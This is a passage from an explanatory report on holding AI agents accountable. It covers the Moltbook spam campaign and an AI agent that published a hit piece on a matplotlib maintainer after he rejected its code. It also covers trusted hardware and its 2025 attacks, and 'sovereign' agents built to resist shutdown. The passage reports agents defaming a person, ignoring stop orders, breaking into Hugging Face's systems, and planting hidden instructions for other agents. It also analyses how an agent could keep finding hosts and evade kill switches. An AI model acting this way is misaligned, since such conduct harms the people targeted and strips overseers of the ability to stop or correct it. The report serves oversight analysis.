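Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments on Moltbook in the first part of the study. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person was running all four. Their share later fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes in the abstract to action by the platform. But the accounts posted nearly all of their comments on a single day, 5 February, so the person may simply have stopped. Other accounts soon replaced some of the lost volume, and one of them posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours. Of the comments Li collected, 39% had no author's name attached, so an outsider could not have known which account to report.

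Spam went beyond the four accounts. *Form Without Function* (2026) collected 971,325 links from the site and found 80.2% of them in comments, in a pattern that looked like automated spam. *When Agents Talk* also found people getting around the checks meant to admit only agents. Some of them posted text with hidden instructions for agents to follow, a kind of abuse with no close equivalent on a forum for humans.

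Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported, and Moltbook's two founders joined Meta's "superintelligence" lab. The price was not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Within days the site had new terms of service that make human users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

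Such a term helps only when the platform knows who the user is. An owner can now claim an agent by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. On 1 October 2026, Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were verified and linked to a human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame. Many of the others may be inactive. The site also has a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to prove that the poster is a machine, but Exame points out that passing it does not show that the machine acts without human direction.

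Moltbook has become easier to moderate in one respect, because posting is concentrated in fewer accounts. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts during the viral phase. Moltbook still could not stop the agents behind those accounts from running elsewhere.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The second case happened in February 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Programmers download it about 130 million times a month, according to a copy of his first post on the case at Longterm Wiki. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the case, recounts that the proposal was clearly the work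 of an AI and that Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and that it had set this task aside for beginners. He could enforce the rule himself because he and his colleagues decide what enters the library, but he had no such control over what the agent published about him.

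GitHub had more power. It controlled the agent's account and, judging by the blog's web address, also hosted the page with the attack, so it could have removed both. Yet the account was still active when Shambaugh wrote again a few days later. GitHub had limited reason to act. The post was hostile, but whether it broke a rule or a law was debatable, and about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. Section 230 would also have made it hard for him to sue GitHub over a post that somebody else had written, so any legal claim he had was against the author.

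Nobody knew who that was. Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" and asked whether someone could plot the agent's activity by time of day, the same kind of clue Li used on Moltbook, to help work out how it was operating. He could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack or the agent had produced it from a general instruction about its personality, which OpenClaw agents can rewrite themselves.

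The owner came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that this person called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post at Longterm Wiki, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched among models from several providers, so no provider saw everything it was doing. The owner left it running for six days after the attack appeared and did not explain why.

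This set-up was partly a normal precaution. The owner said that the separate accounts kept personal data from leaking, and Krebs on Security describes careful isolation as a core principle of securing agents. But the separation also meant that the accounts did not lead back to a person. A court might have ordered GitHub to hand over its registration records, but these may have contained little more than an email address created for the agent.

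A known publisher is much easier to correct, as Ars Technica's coverage of the dispute shows. The news site published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. After he complained publicly, it took the article down and admitted the error. Unlike MJ Rathbun's owner, the site had a name, editors and a reputation at stake.

### The case against platform power

A stronger platform would have helped in both cases. But many people object to giving platforms more power, because a company that can stop a harmful agent can also silence a lawful user, by mistake or for its own benefit, and outsiders have little way to check why it acted.

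An incident on Instagram in October 2026 illustrates the objection. The official page of No Kings, an American protest movement, went offline for about 90 minutes while activists were mobilising across the country. According to Garbage Day's newsletter article *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude*, Meta said its systems had mistakenly flagged the account as a bot. They had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles and posts through the account, in bursts of about four times the earlier volume. A No Kings spokesperson replied that this made no sense because the group had posted only a few times that day.

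Both statements could be true, since a tool that only reads leaves no posts behind. But Meta holds the logs, so nobody outside the company can check. Garbage Day also points out that Meta had launched its own AI agent a month earlier, which gives it a commercial motive to keep rival agents off its services. That does not prove the motive played a part, but Meta decides how competitors' agents may use Instagram while selling an agent itself.

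Defenders of moderation answer that law can make platforms explain their decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user why. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free internal appeal, which they may not leave entirely to software. The user can then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms must also publish regular reports on what they remove. Section 230 imposes no comparable duties, so appeals in the United States depend mostly on what each company chooses to offer.

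These duties work best for mistakes that don't need to be corrected quickly. The No Kings page was restored in an hour and a half, faster than most appeals would have been, but it was still down for part of the day it was needed. Appeals may have a side benefit when an agent runs the account, because an owner who wants it back has to contact the platform and argue for it, though an owner with 87 other accounts has little reason to do so.

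Some critics object to one company writing the rules and being able to close accounts, even when users have a right of appeal. This is one reason people build networks without a central moderator. Federated social networks keep moderators but let each server set its own rules. On other networks, nobody can remove a post. If the attack on Shambaugh had appeared on one of those, Shambaugh could have asked only the agent's unknown owner to take it down.

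## Who can stop an agent at each layer of a decentralised network

Suppose the trading agent's user moves it from the ordinary cloud to a TEE on a decentralised compute network, where it runs its own copy of an open-weight model and alone controls its private key. The agent still cannot work without the people who own the machine it runs on, operate the cables and keep the ledger.

### The six layers

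Hu and Rong divide the infrastructure under such an agent into the physical network, internet protocols, the blockchain, the decentralised compute network and the TEE, with the agent as a sixth layer on top. One purchase by the trading agent involves all six. The model chooses a token (agent) inside a protected area of a processor (TEE) on a stranger's machine (compute network). The machine sends the signed order as packets of data (internet protocols) through cables (physical network) to the validators, who enter the purchase in the ledger (blockchain).

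| Layer and operators | What they can see | What they can stop | What stopping it would cost others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical network: telecoms companies | How much data a line carries, but not encrypted content | All traffic on a line | Everyone who shares the line loses service |
| Internet protocols: internet service providers | Which addresses exchange data, and when | Traffic to or from one address | Little, unless other customers share the address |
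| Blockchain: validators | Every payment and balance, but not who is behind an account | One validator can delay a payment, and a large majority acting together can block it | Other users may doubt that their own payments are safe |
| Decentralised compute network: owners of machines | That somebody has rented the machine, and how busy it is | Any job on their own machine | Other jobs on the machine may stop too, and the owner loses the rent |
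| TEE: makers of processors | Nothing inside a running TEE | Nothing directly, though they could stop vouching for a type of processor | Every customer with that processor loses the same assurance |
| Agent: anyone who kept a power to intervene | Whatever the agent's design reveals to them | The whole agent, if its design allows that | Almost nothing |

The machine's owner can stop the agent most easily, by unplugging the machine, but may not know the agent is running on it. Hu and Rong write that owners who host a TEE "literally cannot know what computation they are hosting". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), points out that blockchains are public by default. Validators can therefore see every trade the agent makes, but one validator alone can do little to stop the agent.

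To stop this agent, somebody therefore has to connect the account on the ledger with the machine in the owner's rack. The rent may provide a link, because the agent pays it through smart contracts on a public ledger, but the ledger shows only the owner's account, not a name or street address.

Hu and Rong conclude that the operators at each layer cannot technically comply with content-based orders. This is convincing for an order such as "carry no market manipulation", since an internet provider cannot recognise manipulation in encrypted traffic. It is less convincing for an order that names its target, because an internet provider can disconnect a named address without reading its traffic, and an owner can switch off a named machine.

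Hu and Rong's account of validators also goes too far for Ethereum, whose slashing rules do not punish a validator for leaving out a payment. They argue that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the protocol's rules and face financial penalties. The practical result is still close to what they describe, unless most validators refuse together, as might happen under sanctions.

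### Infrastructural hardness

"Infrastructural hardness" covers resistance to collapse as well as to intervention. A compute network can collapse without anyone ordering it to close, for example if the digital tokens it pays machine owners lose their value and the owners leave. Hu and Rong name six properties that make a system harder but give no scale for measuring them. The scores below, from 0 (soft) to 2 (hard), are a rough illustration of how the trading agent's old and new infrastructure would compare.

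| Property | Ordinary cloud | TEE on rented decentralised machines |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised execution: how many independent computers do the work, and where | 0: one company's servers | 1: one machine at a time runs the model, but others could replace it |
| Cryptographic self-custody: whether the agent alone controls its keys and money | 0: the user and the payment firm control the money | 2: only the agent has the key |
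| Protocol-mediated governance: whether changing the rules takes wide agreement | 0: each company sets its own terms | 2: changing the ledger takes the agreement of many validators and users |
| Economic resilience: whether the agent can keep paying if one provider fails | 0: one payment firm holds all the money | 1: the agent can pay any supplier, as long as its trades earn enough |
| Code immutability: whether anyone can alter the program after release | 0: the user can rewrite it at any time | 2: neither the user nor the machine's owner can edit it |
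| Path dependency: how far earlier choices limit later changes | 0: the user can add a stop button next week | 2: a stop button left out at the start is very hard to add |
| Total | 0 out of 12 | 10 out of 12 |

The agent uses the same model in both columns. If the user replaced it with a fixed rule to buy $200 of one token every Monday, neither total would change. A more intelligent model could even make the agent easier to stop, if the best model for trading were closed and its provider could cut the agent off.

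A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent trade without asking anyone, but an administrator can still shut down the server the agent runs on. For this reason, Allen and colleagues reject the common industry claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

A total score is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop an agent, because a high score at one layer doesn't make up for a low one at another. If the trading agent had received its own private key while it was still on the ordinary cloud, its score for self-custody would have risen from 0 to 2, but the cloud host could still have switched it off.

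### How refusals combine

The trading agent needs a processor, an internet connection, a ledger and a model at the same time. If it loses any one of these and cannot replace it, it stops. But where many suppliers offer the same thing, the agent can switch to another when one refuses, so cutting it off requires all of them to refuse.

Both rules have a simple form if the refusals are independent of each other:

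chance that a layer fails = (chance that one supplier refuses)^(number of interchangeable suppliers)

chance that the agent stops = 1 − (chance that the first layer holds × chance that the second holds × …)

Suppose 50 owners have machines that could run the agent, and each would independently refuse it with probability 0.9. The chance that all 50 refuse is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the agent would almost certainly find a host. This result depends heavily on both numbers. If each owner refused with probability 0.99, all 50 would refuse about 61% of the time. With only five owners, each refusing with probability 0.9, the figure would be about 59%.

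Suppose the agent also depends on a closed model, whose only provider would cut it off with probability 0.3. The chance that the agent stops is then 1 − (0.995 × 0.7), or about 30%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the model provider, so someone who wanted to stop the agent would do better to contact that company than to write to 50 machine owners.

The calculation for the owners assumes that each decides independently, but in practice one event can change many decisions at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the countries where all 50 owners live ban hosting unsupervised trading agents, and that every owner would obey the ban. Without a ban, each owner refuses with probability 0.8. Each owner's overall probability of refusing is still 0.9 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8), but the chance that all 50 refuse rises from 0.5% to just over 50%, because they all refuse if the ban passes.

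Shared software can have the same effect. All 50 owners probably run the same program to receive jobs from the compute network. If its developers release an update that rejects the agent's jobs, and the owners install it without much thought, the developers have in effect decided for all of them. A bug could also cause the program to reject the jobs by accident. Owners can also share a supplier without knowing it. If 30 of the 50 rent their machines from the same hosting company, that company can stop 30 of the agent's possible hosts, even if the marketplace lists them as separate members.

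An agent has to send its payments to the blockchain through a node, a computer connected to the blockchain's network. If the agent always uses one company's node, that company can block its payments by refusing to pass them on, even if thousands of validators would have accepted them. The agent can switch to another node only if its software allows it to.

Compute networks also give owners reasons to keep serving customers. Lui and colleagues list the safeguards these networks use, including rewards and slashing at io.net and reputation at Render. These safeguards are meant to deter owners from cheating or failing to deliver. But the software may be unable to distinguish an owner who drops the trading agent during a paid job for good reasons from one whose machine is unreliable.

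### Attacks on the protected hardware

Much of the trading agent's hardness score depends on the TEE preventing the machine's owner from accessing the agent's key and code. In autumn 2025, three sets of findings cast doubt on that protection.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could use an attack called WireTap to recover secrets from SGX, one of Intel's TEEs. With another attack, Battering RAM, a group from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham could both read and change the protected memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost about 1,000 dollars for WireTap and less than 50 dollars for Battering RAM. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

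The WireTap researchers then extended their work to newer DDR5 memory with an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, it can extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEEs. The stolen keys can also undermine remote attestation for Nvidia's AI processors, so a machine's owner could run an AI program without protection while appearing to run it inside a TEE.

The manufacturers didn't dispute these results but denied that their products had failed. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection, and Intel (2025) repeated this after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise classed physical attacks as out of scope and said the company planned no mitigations.

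*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, rejects this defence on the grounds that these products are supposed to withstand physical access. Allen and colleagues are closer to the manufacturers' view, explaining that TEEs for servers were always meant to protect against hostile software, such as a compromised operating system. Intel's original SGX had stronger memory encryption but could protect only a small amount of memory. To protect terabytes, the manufacturers chose a faster method in which identical data always looks identical after encryption, and TEE.fail exploits this.

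The disagreement matters less in an ordinary cloud. Microsoft or Google keeps its servers in guarded buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the machines, so the TEE needs to stop only software attacks. On a decentralised compute network, the machine may be in the garage of a stranger, who is the person the TEE is supposed to keep out. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the machine's owner may well have. The protection is therefore weakest in the kind of deployment Hu and Rong describe as hard.

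Some attacks do not need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responded to researchers' claim that a host could infer sensitive data from a TEE by observing how programs use shared parts of the processor. It said programmers can prevent this by following Intel's security guidance. The trading agent's protection would then depend on how carefully somebody wrote its software before launching it.

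#### What a broken TEE changes

The owner of a machine can switch it off without breaking into the TEE. Breaking in would also let the owner see what the agent is doing and take its private key. With the key, the owner could empty the agent's account, and an agent that cannot pay its rent will soon stop.

Anyone who breaks in gains this kind of override power. Police who seized the machine could in principle use that power to recover stolen money, but a dishonest owner could also use it to rob an agent that had done nothing wrong. The Hacker News mentions a similar danger for Phala and other blockchain networks that use SGX, where a successful attacker could expose confidential transactions or collect unearned rewards.

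Having many possible hosts protects the agent from shutdown, because every owner would have to refuse to host it. It also exposes the agent to theft, because one dishonest owner is enough to rob it. If 50 owners host the agent in turn and each has a 1% chance of extracting its key, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Allen and colleagues describe a possible fix in which the attestation also proves that the processor is a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. That would give the agent's followers better grounds to trust it, but it would also put the agent back in a building whose known operator can switch it off.

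#### A few manufacturers behind many machines

Most of the TEEs come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, however many people own the machines. These companies cannot intervene in a running TEE, as Hu and Rong point out, so none of them could order the trading agent to halt. But outsiders rely on the manufacturer's system to check an attestation. If a manufacturer withdrew support for a type of processor, an agent running on it might continue but be unable to prove to its followers, or to other services, what code it runs.

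Allen and colleagues warn that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing a valid attestation for a fake TEE, though they do not claim that anyone has done so. The conspirators could place the fake TEE on a compute network without anyone noticing, and an agent that moved there would expose its secrets to the people it was meant to be protected from. They would not necessarily be able to see inside a TEE that is already running.

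The layers are also less separate than Hu and Rong's list suggests. According to Allen and colleagues, Ethereum's block-building systems use trusted computing for nearly half of the blocks they assemble. A serious flaw in one type of processor could therefore disrupt both the trading agent's host and part of the blockchain at once, so the calculation that treats the two layers as independent would overestimate the agent's chance of survival.

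### Whether these networks can run large models

The trading agent is only as independent as the model it can run by itself. The largest models have trillions of parameters, too many for one ordinary processor. Allen and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a big open-weight model that is still manageable. It has 671 billion parameters and can run on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. That hardware is expensive for a hobby investor's agent, but a well-equipped owner on a compute network could supply it.

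#### Speed

The 16 processors work best in one building, where fast connections link them. If owners in different cities each contributed a few, the processors would have to pass intermediate results over the public internet. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the calculation runs through the model from beginning to end.

Suppose four sites each hold a quarter of the model and every hand-over between them takes 50 milliseconds. The hand-overs then add 0.2 seconds per token, so a 600-token answer takes two minutes, not counting computation. Fifty milliseconds is a plausible delay, since Allen and colleagues cite about 73 milliseconds between Amazon's data centres in the eastern and western United States in November 2025. Two minutes would annoy somebody chatting with the model but hardly matter to an agent that trades once a day.

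Distance matters much less when one site holds the whole model, because the question and the answer each cross the network only once. *WANSpec* (2026) took more than 900,000 measurements between Amazon's data-centre regions and found that requests to language models could spend longer queuing at the data centre than travelling between continents. A distant region with a short queue sometimes answered sooner than a nearby one.

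Engineers are working on the harder case, where many owners each hold part of a model. *Parallax* (2025) describes a system that divides open models among volunteers' processors according to their speeds and connections, then picks a route through them for each request. It was faster than earlier decentralised systems, which is a lower standard than matching a data centre. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, which tackles the same problem by reducing the communication load between machines. The paper lists powerful gaming hardware among the machines that could each run part of a model.

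Running the model inside a TEE adds little delay. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's version slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. Multi-party computation keeps data secret without special hardware by dividing the work among several computers so that none has access to all the data. But a leading system takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a trading decision of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours. An agent that wants to hide its workings from its host therefore has little choice but to use a TEE, despite the attacks of 2025.

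#### Cost

Decentralised compute networks compete mainly on price. Allen and colleagues quote the Theta network's advertisement of savings of 50% to 70% in late 2025, and a figure from Akash of 70% to 85% on average compared with Amazon's cloud. Both come from the sellers and refer to the price of the hardware. A customer cares about the price of the finished job, which also depends on how long it takes:

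relative cost of a job = relative price per hour × relative time taken

A job on a processor that costs 70% less per hour still costs 20% more overall if slow connections make it take four times as long (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, including running a trained model, to be cheaper on decentralised networks, but say that nobody has compared the costs systematically. The trading agent's daily decision is a small job, so cost alone probably would not make it return to the ordinary cloud.

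#### Training

Training a model from scratch is far more demanding than running one, and can take tens of thousands of processors that constantly exchange results. As of August 2026, the largest decentralised training project that Allen and colleagues knew of was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Intellect-1, in November 2024, had 10 billion. This is rapid growth, but Covenant-72B is still about a ninth of the size of DeepSeek-R1, and its developers did not report how its efficiency compares with training in a single data centre.

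The trading agent can avoid this limit by using an open-weight model, but the company that published it can withhold the next one. The agent would then be left with an older model while its competitors moved to better ones, and it might eventually lose too much money to pay its rent.

#### Fewer suppliers for larger models

Running a large model also makes it more likely that every possible host refuses the agent. Of the 50 owners in the earlier calculation, perhaps only three have 16 H100 processors with fast connections between them, as well as a TEE. If each refuses independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all three refuse is 0.9^3, or about 73%. The trading agent could switch to a small model that any of the 50 machines can run, which would lower the chance of shutdown to about 0.5% again, but it would probably make worse trades.

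## Where approval and moderation fail: agents that have run without a single operator

Hu and Rong argue that human approval fails on fully decentralised infrastructure because an agent there may never have to wait for a person's permission. The agent signs its own payments, a TEE hides how it reaches its decisions, and the blockchain carries out any valid order. They add that such systems are designed to remove people so that nobody has to trust a third party. Platform moderation fails too, in their view, because the agent does not depend on any single platform. If one copy disappears, anyone can launch the same open-source code somewhere else.

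They conclude that the layers beneath such an agent make traditional accountability mechanisms "categorically inapplicable". This claim can be tested against the conditions that approval and moderation need. In the hardest case, the trading agent has its own copy of an open-weight model, runs on rented machines and holds a private key that no one else has, and its user launched it without any means of stopping it.

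### Which conditions of approval fail

No one has to approve the agent's payments, because Ethereum's validators do not check whether a person agreed to them. The user could have required approval by keeping the money in a smart contract that also needs the user's signature, but did not. Hu and Rong write that the blockchain ensures that no human can veto transactions, which is not true of money held in such a contract.

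The user can't enforce a refusal either. They may still be able to tell the agent to stop trading, but it may not obey, as in Summer Yue's case, and they don't know whose machine to switch off.

The user has less visibility but can still review the agent's payments on the public ledger, though only after the money has gone. The ledger doesn't show what the agent had read or planned, so someone reading it has no more context than the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues who saw only the details of an action. Those volunteers approved more harmful requests than the ones who also saw the earlier steps.

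Moving an agent to another network does not make its user any worse at judging trades. But time to review a payment is of little use unless the payment has to wait for the user's approval. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, less time than those volunteers typically took to decide, so a payment could be in the ledger before the user had finished reading about it.

### Where moderation still works

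Whether moderation works depends on what the agent is doing. The trading agent posts, pays and computes, and different operators handle each activity.

| Condition | Posts on a company's social network | Payments on a permissionless blockchain | Computing on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can see the conduct | Survives: the company can read the posts | Survives in part: the ledger shows payments but not the reasons for them | Fails: the owner sees only a busy machine |
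| The operator can link it to an account or a person | An account, yes; a person, often not | An account, yes; a person, usually not | Weakens: rent payments may give a clue |
| The operator controls something hard to replace | Survives: a new account has no followers | Fails for any single validator | Weakens: another owner can host the agent, unless few have suitable machines |
| The operator has a reason to act | Survives: fraud drives away users and advertisers | Weakens: refusing one payment gains a validator little | Weakens: the owner would lose the rent |

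Suppose the agent again buys a token and posts a false tip about it. Nobody can easily block the purchase, but the agent needs an audience to push up the price, and the company that runs the social network where it posts can delete the tip and suspend the account. Moderation therefore remains largely effective against harm that needs an audience, but it does very little against harm that needs only money and computing power, such as exploiting a flaw in somebody else's smart contract.

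The person behind an account can be impossible to identify on centralised platforms too. Scott Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent that attacked him on GitHub, a site run by an ordinary company. Decentralisation makes identification harder mainly by removing the payment firm, which would often have known its customer's name.

Hu and Rong's point about relaunching the code also needs a qualification. A relaunched trading agent would run the same program, but it would start without the suspended account's followers and, unless somebody had kept the key, without the old agent's money. Removing one copy can therefore do lasting damage to an agent whose power comes from its reputation or savings, but does little to one whose power comes only from its code.

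### Auditing and assessment before release

An auditor normally examines a system's inputs, outputs and inner workings. Hu and Rong argue that a TEE prevents this, because the protection that stops the machine's owner from tampering with the agent also stops an auditor from looking inside.

For the trading agent, an auditor could still do part of the job. The agent's payments and posts are public. If its user published the code, the auditor could use remote attestation to confirm that the agent runs that code, then test a separate copy of the program and model. The agent's memory would remain hidden, which is a serious gap. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) explains that an agent of this kind usually has a fixed model, so its behaviour over time depends on its written profile, its stored memories and what it encounters. Two initially identical copies of the trading agent could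 behave quite differently a month later if one had stored a false rumour as fact.

Opening the TEE would not solve the whole problem either. Allen and colleagues point out that even someone with a model's parameters has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. Auditors of ordinary cloud agents face this difficulty too. Allen and colleagues also reject the idea that recording a model's answers on a blockchain makes it trustworthy. Such a record does not by itself prove that the named model produced the answer, and even if it did, the answer could still be bad.

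A regulator who wants to require assessment before release needs a point at which somebody can hold the agent back, but nobody approves new agents on a permissionless network. Hu and Rong add that an agent may later change its behaviour or create new agents, so an early assessment can go out of date.

This rules out a compulsory check at launch, but not an earlier one. The company that trains an open-weight model can test it before publishing the parameters, and governments know who most of these companies are. But that test covers the model, not the agent that somebody later builds with it, and the model can easily be changed afterwards. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers have shown that a few hours of further training can remove an open-weight model's safety guardrails entirely.

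### What counts as a sovereign agent

Researchers disagree about whether any agent has yet reached the hard end of the scale, partly because they define "sovereign" differently.

Hu and Rong's definition is "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". An agent can meet it without having aims of its own, and a group of people acting together may still be able to stop the agent. The earlier paper by Hu and colleagues has a stricter requirement, that no higher power can override the agent's decisions. An agent on Ethereum would struggle to meet this requirement, because in 2016 a majority of users agreed to a new version of the ledger that returned stolen money.

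Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper whose co-authors include the computer scientist Dawn Song, require four characteristics:

- Operational independence: the agent works without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can continue on other infrastructure, which makes it hard for any one party to shut down.
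- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods when conditions change.

They assume that the developer sets the agent's overall goal and that the agent does not rewrite it. "Sovereign" here describes only how an agent keeps running, not whether it still pursues its developer's goal.

The third definition comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) reported on its paper in November and described the danger as agents that never stop. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news report, says the CNAS researcher Ben Hayum uses "sovereign" for agents that pursue their own survival independently of human oversight. He sees three ways this could happen: somebody could tell an agent to survive, somebody could give it a task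 so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent could conclude that it must keep running to complete its task. The last two need no malice. For example, a user who told the trading agent to "keep growing the money" would have given it a task with no end.

Hayum distinguishes these from "persistent" agents, his term for those that escaped the control of OpenAI and other companies in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) stresses that no human directed the intrusion. But the agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout and did not copy themselves elsewhere, so the company could have switched the machines off, though for a time it didn't know it needed to. Hyperdimensional's essay *On the Loose* therefore calls the agents rogue but not sovereign.

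The definitions give different answers when applied to the same systems:

| Definition | The trading agent in its hardest form | A smart contract that pays a fixed sum every month | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Rong | Sovereign, if it can continue after one host switches it off | Sovereign, if nobody wrote in a way to stop it | Not sovereign: OpenAI could end them |
| Qu and colleagues | Sovereign only if it also covers its costs and adapts | Not sovereign: it cannot adapt | Not sovereign: they depended on OpenAI's machines |
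| CNAS | Sovereign only if it works to keep itself running | Not sovereign: it pursues nothing | Not sovereign: they were "persistent" |

Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. They say researchers still have to establish which of these threats are realistic. "Unstoppable" is a stronger claim than Hu and Rong's definition, because an agent that no single party can stop may still stop when many parties act or its money runs out.

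### Four agents that their builders or observers called independent

#### Truth Terminal

Hu and colleagues date the start of the trend to 17 June 2024, when Truth Terminal debuted. Andy Ayrey created this chatbot as a performance art experiment and gave it an account on X, where its provocative posts attracted a following. It asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its supporters then launched GOAT, a memecoin (a digital token whose price depends on jokes and attention rather than a product), which peaked at a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024.

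The billion dollars was the market value of all the coins, so the headline could be true even if the agent did not own most of them. Much of the agent's success also came from people. Ayrey built it, Andreessen supplied the Bitcoin, and supporters created the coin. Hu and Rong write that the agent asked for the investment "independently", but they present no logs that would show whether anyone selected or edited its messages. They also don't say whether Ayrey could access the wallet himself.

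X could have suspended the account at any time, so Hu and Rong call the agent's sovereignty partial. Suspension would have badly damaged its income, which depended on its fame. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still cited Truth Terminal as a partial form of the agent they define. The two papers by Hu and Rong record no harm by the agent, but people who bought GOAT at its peak lost money, at least on paper.

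#### Freysa

Freysa was a contest in which an agent controlled a pool of prize money and people tried to talk it into paying out. Hu and Rong cite a 2024 account that puts the prize at $50,000. They consider the agent sovereign within this narrow area because its decisions about the money were binding and people could change them only by persuading it.

Nobody had official power to overrule the agent, but everyone who played was trying to. The money was therefore safe only as long as the agent resisted their arguments, which language models are generally bad at doing. Hu and colleagues describe them as oversensitive to small nudges in what they read.

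People had also designed the game and limited the agent to one kind of decision. Hu and Rong don't say where the agent's model ran. If a company supplied it, that company could have ended the contest by cutting off access. Hu and Rong record no harm, and a contest over one pool of money is weak evidence of whether an agent could support itself for years.

#### Spore.fun

Of the three cases Hu and Rong describe, Spore.fun comes closest to the trading agent in its hardest form. Its agents keep their keys in TEEs on Phala, a decentralised compute network, and use the Solana blockchain. Each agent first issues its own digital token, which it needs to fund itself, and can later create new agents. Hu and Rong write that even the people who launched the agents cannot terminate them or read their keys, and call this set-up "near-maximally sovereign".

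That description concerns the design. Hu and Rong do not report any failed attempt to stop one of these agents, or how long a typical agent lasted. Qu and colleagues cite a 2024 account by Phala, which has an interest in making its network sound robust. The protection also depends on the TEEs, and The Hacker News named Phala among the networks that the 2025 attacks on Intel's hardware could affect.

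The agents still depend on people, who write the software that the first agents start from and decide whether to buy the tokens. Qu and colleagues say that most agents of this type rely on a single source of income, usually memecoins, which makes them fragile. Hu and Rong's paper records no harm by Spore.fun's agents.

#### Conway

The Conway platform appeared in February 2026. Its makers claimed to have built AI that could earn the means of its own existence, reproduce and develop without human help, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian report on the CNAS paper. Neither Novosti nor Digi24 reports an independent check of this claim. Both say that Hayum considered agents' abilities limited at the time but thinks they have advanced considerably since.

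The same reports don't describe any particular agent that supported itself on Conway, or any harm that such an agent caused. They also don't identify the companies whose services the platform relied on. Conway is good evidence that people want to build such agents, but weak evidence that anyone has succeeded.

#### Whether such projects last

The market for tokens connected with AI agents gives some idea of how long this kind of funding lasts. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose data now run to 1 September 2026, followed 275 tokens that had a market value in April 2025. Seventeen months later, 195 of them still traded, but their combined value had fallen by 36%, from 18.05 billion to 11.48 billion dollars. Many new tokens had also appeared, most of them tiny. The median token in the 2026 market was worth about 234,000 dollars in total, and 39% were worth less than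 100,000.

In a smaller sample, tokens of projects whose agents trade or manage investments did especially badly. The median surviving token kept 9% of its value, though this figure comes from only a few projects. If the trading agent had held $10,000 in a token of its own and the token had fallen that much, the agent would have had $900 left for rent.

A token that still trades is not proof that any person or agent is still at work behind it. Shen and colleagues looked at 364 projects with both a token and public code. Only 120 had a token worth more than 1 million dollars and code updated in the past 180 days. In another 50, the token still had value but the code had gone stale. The sample also includes blockchains and compute networks run by many people, so it measures the industry around such agents better than the agents themselves.

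### Why builders remove human control

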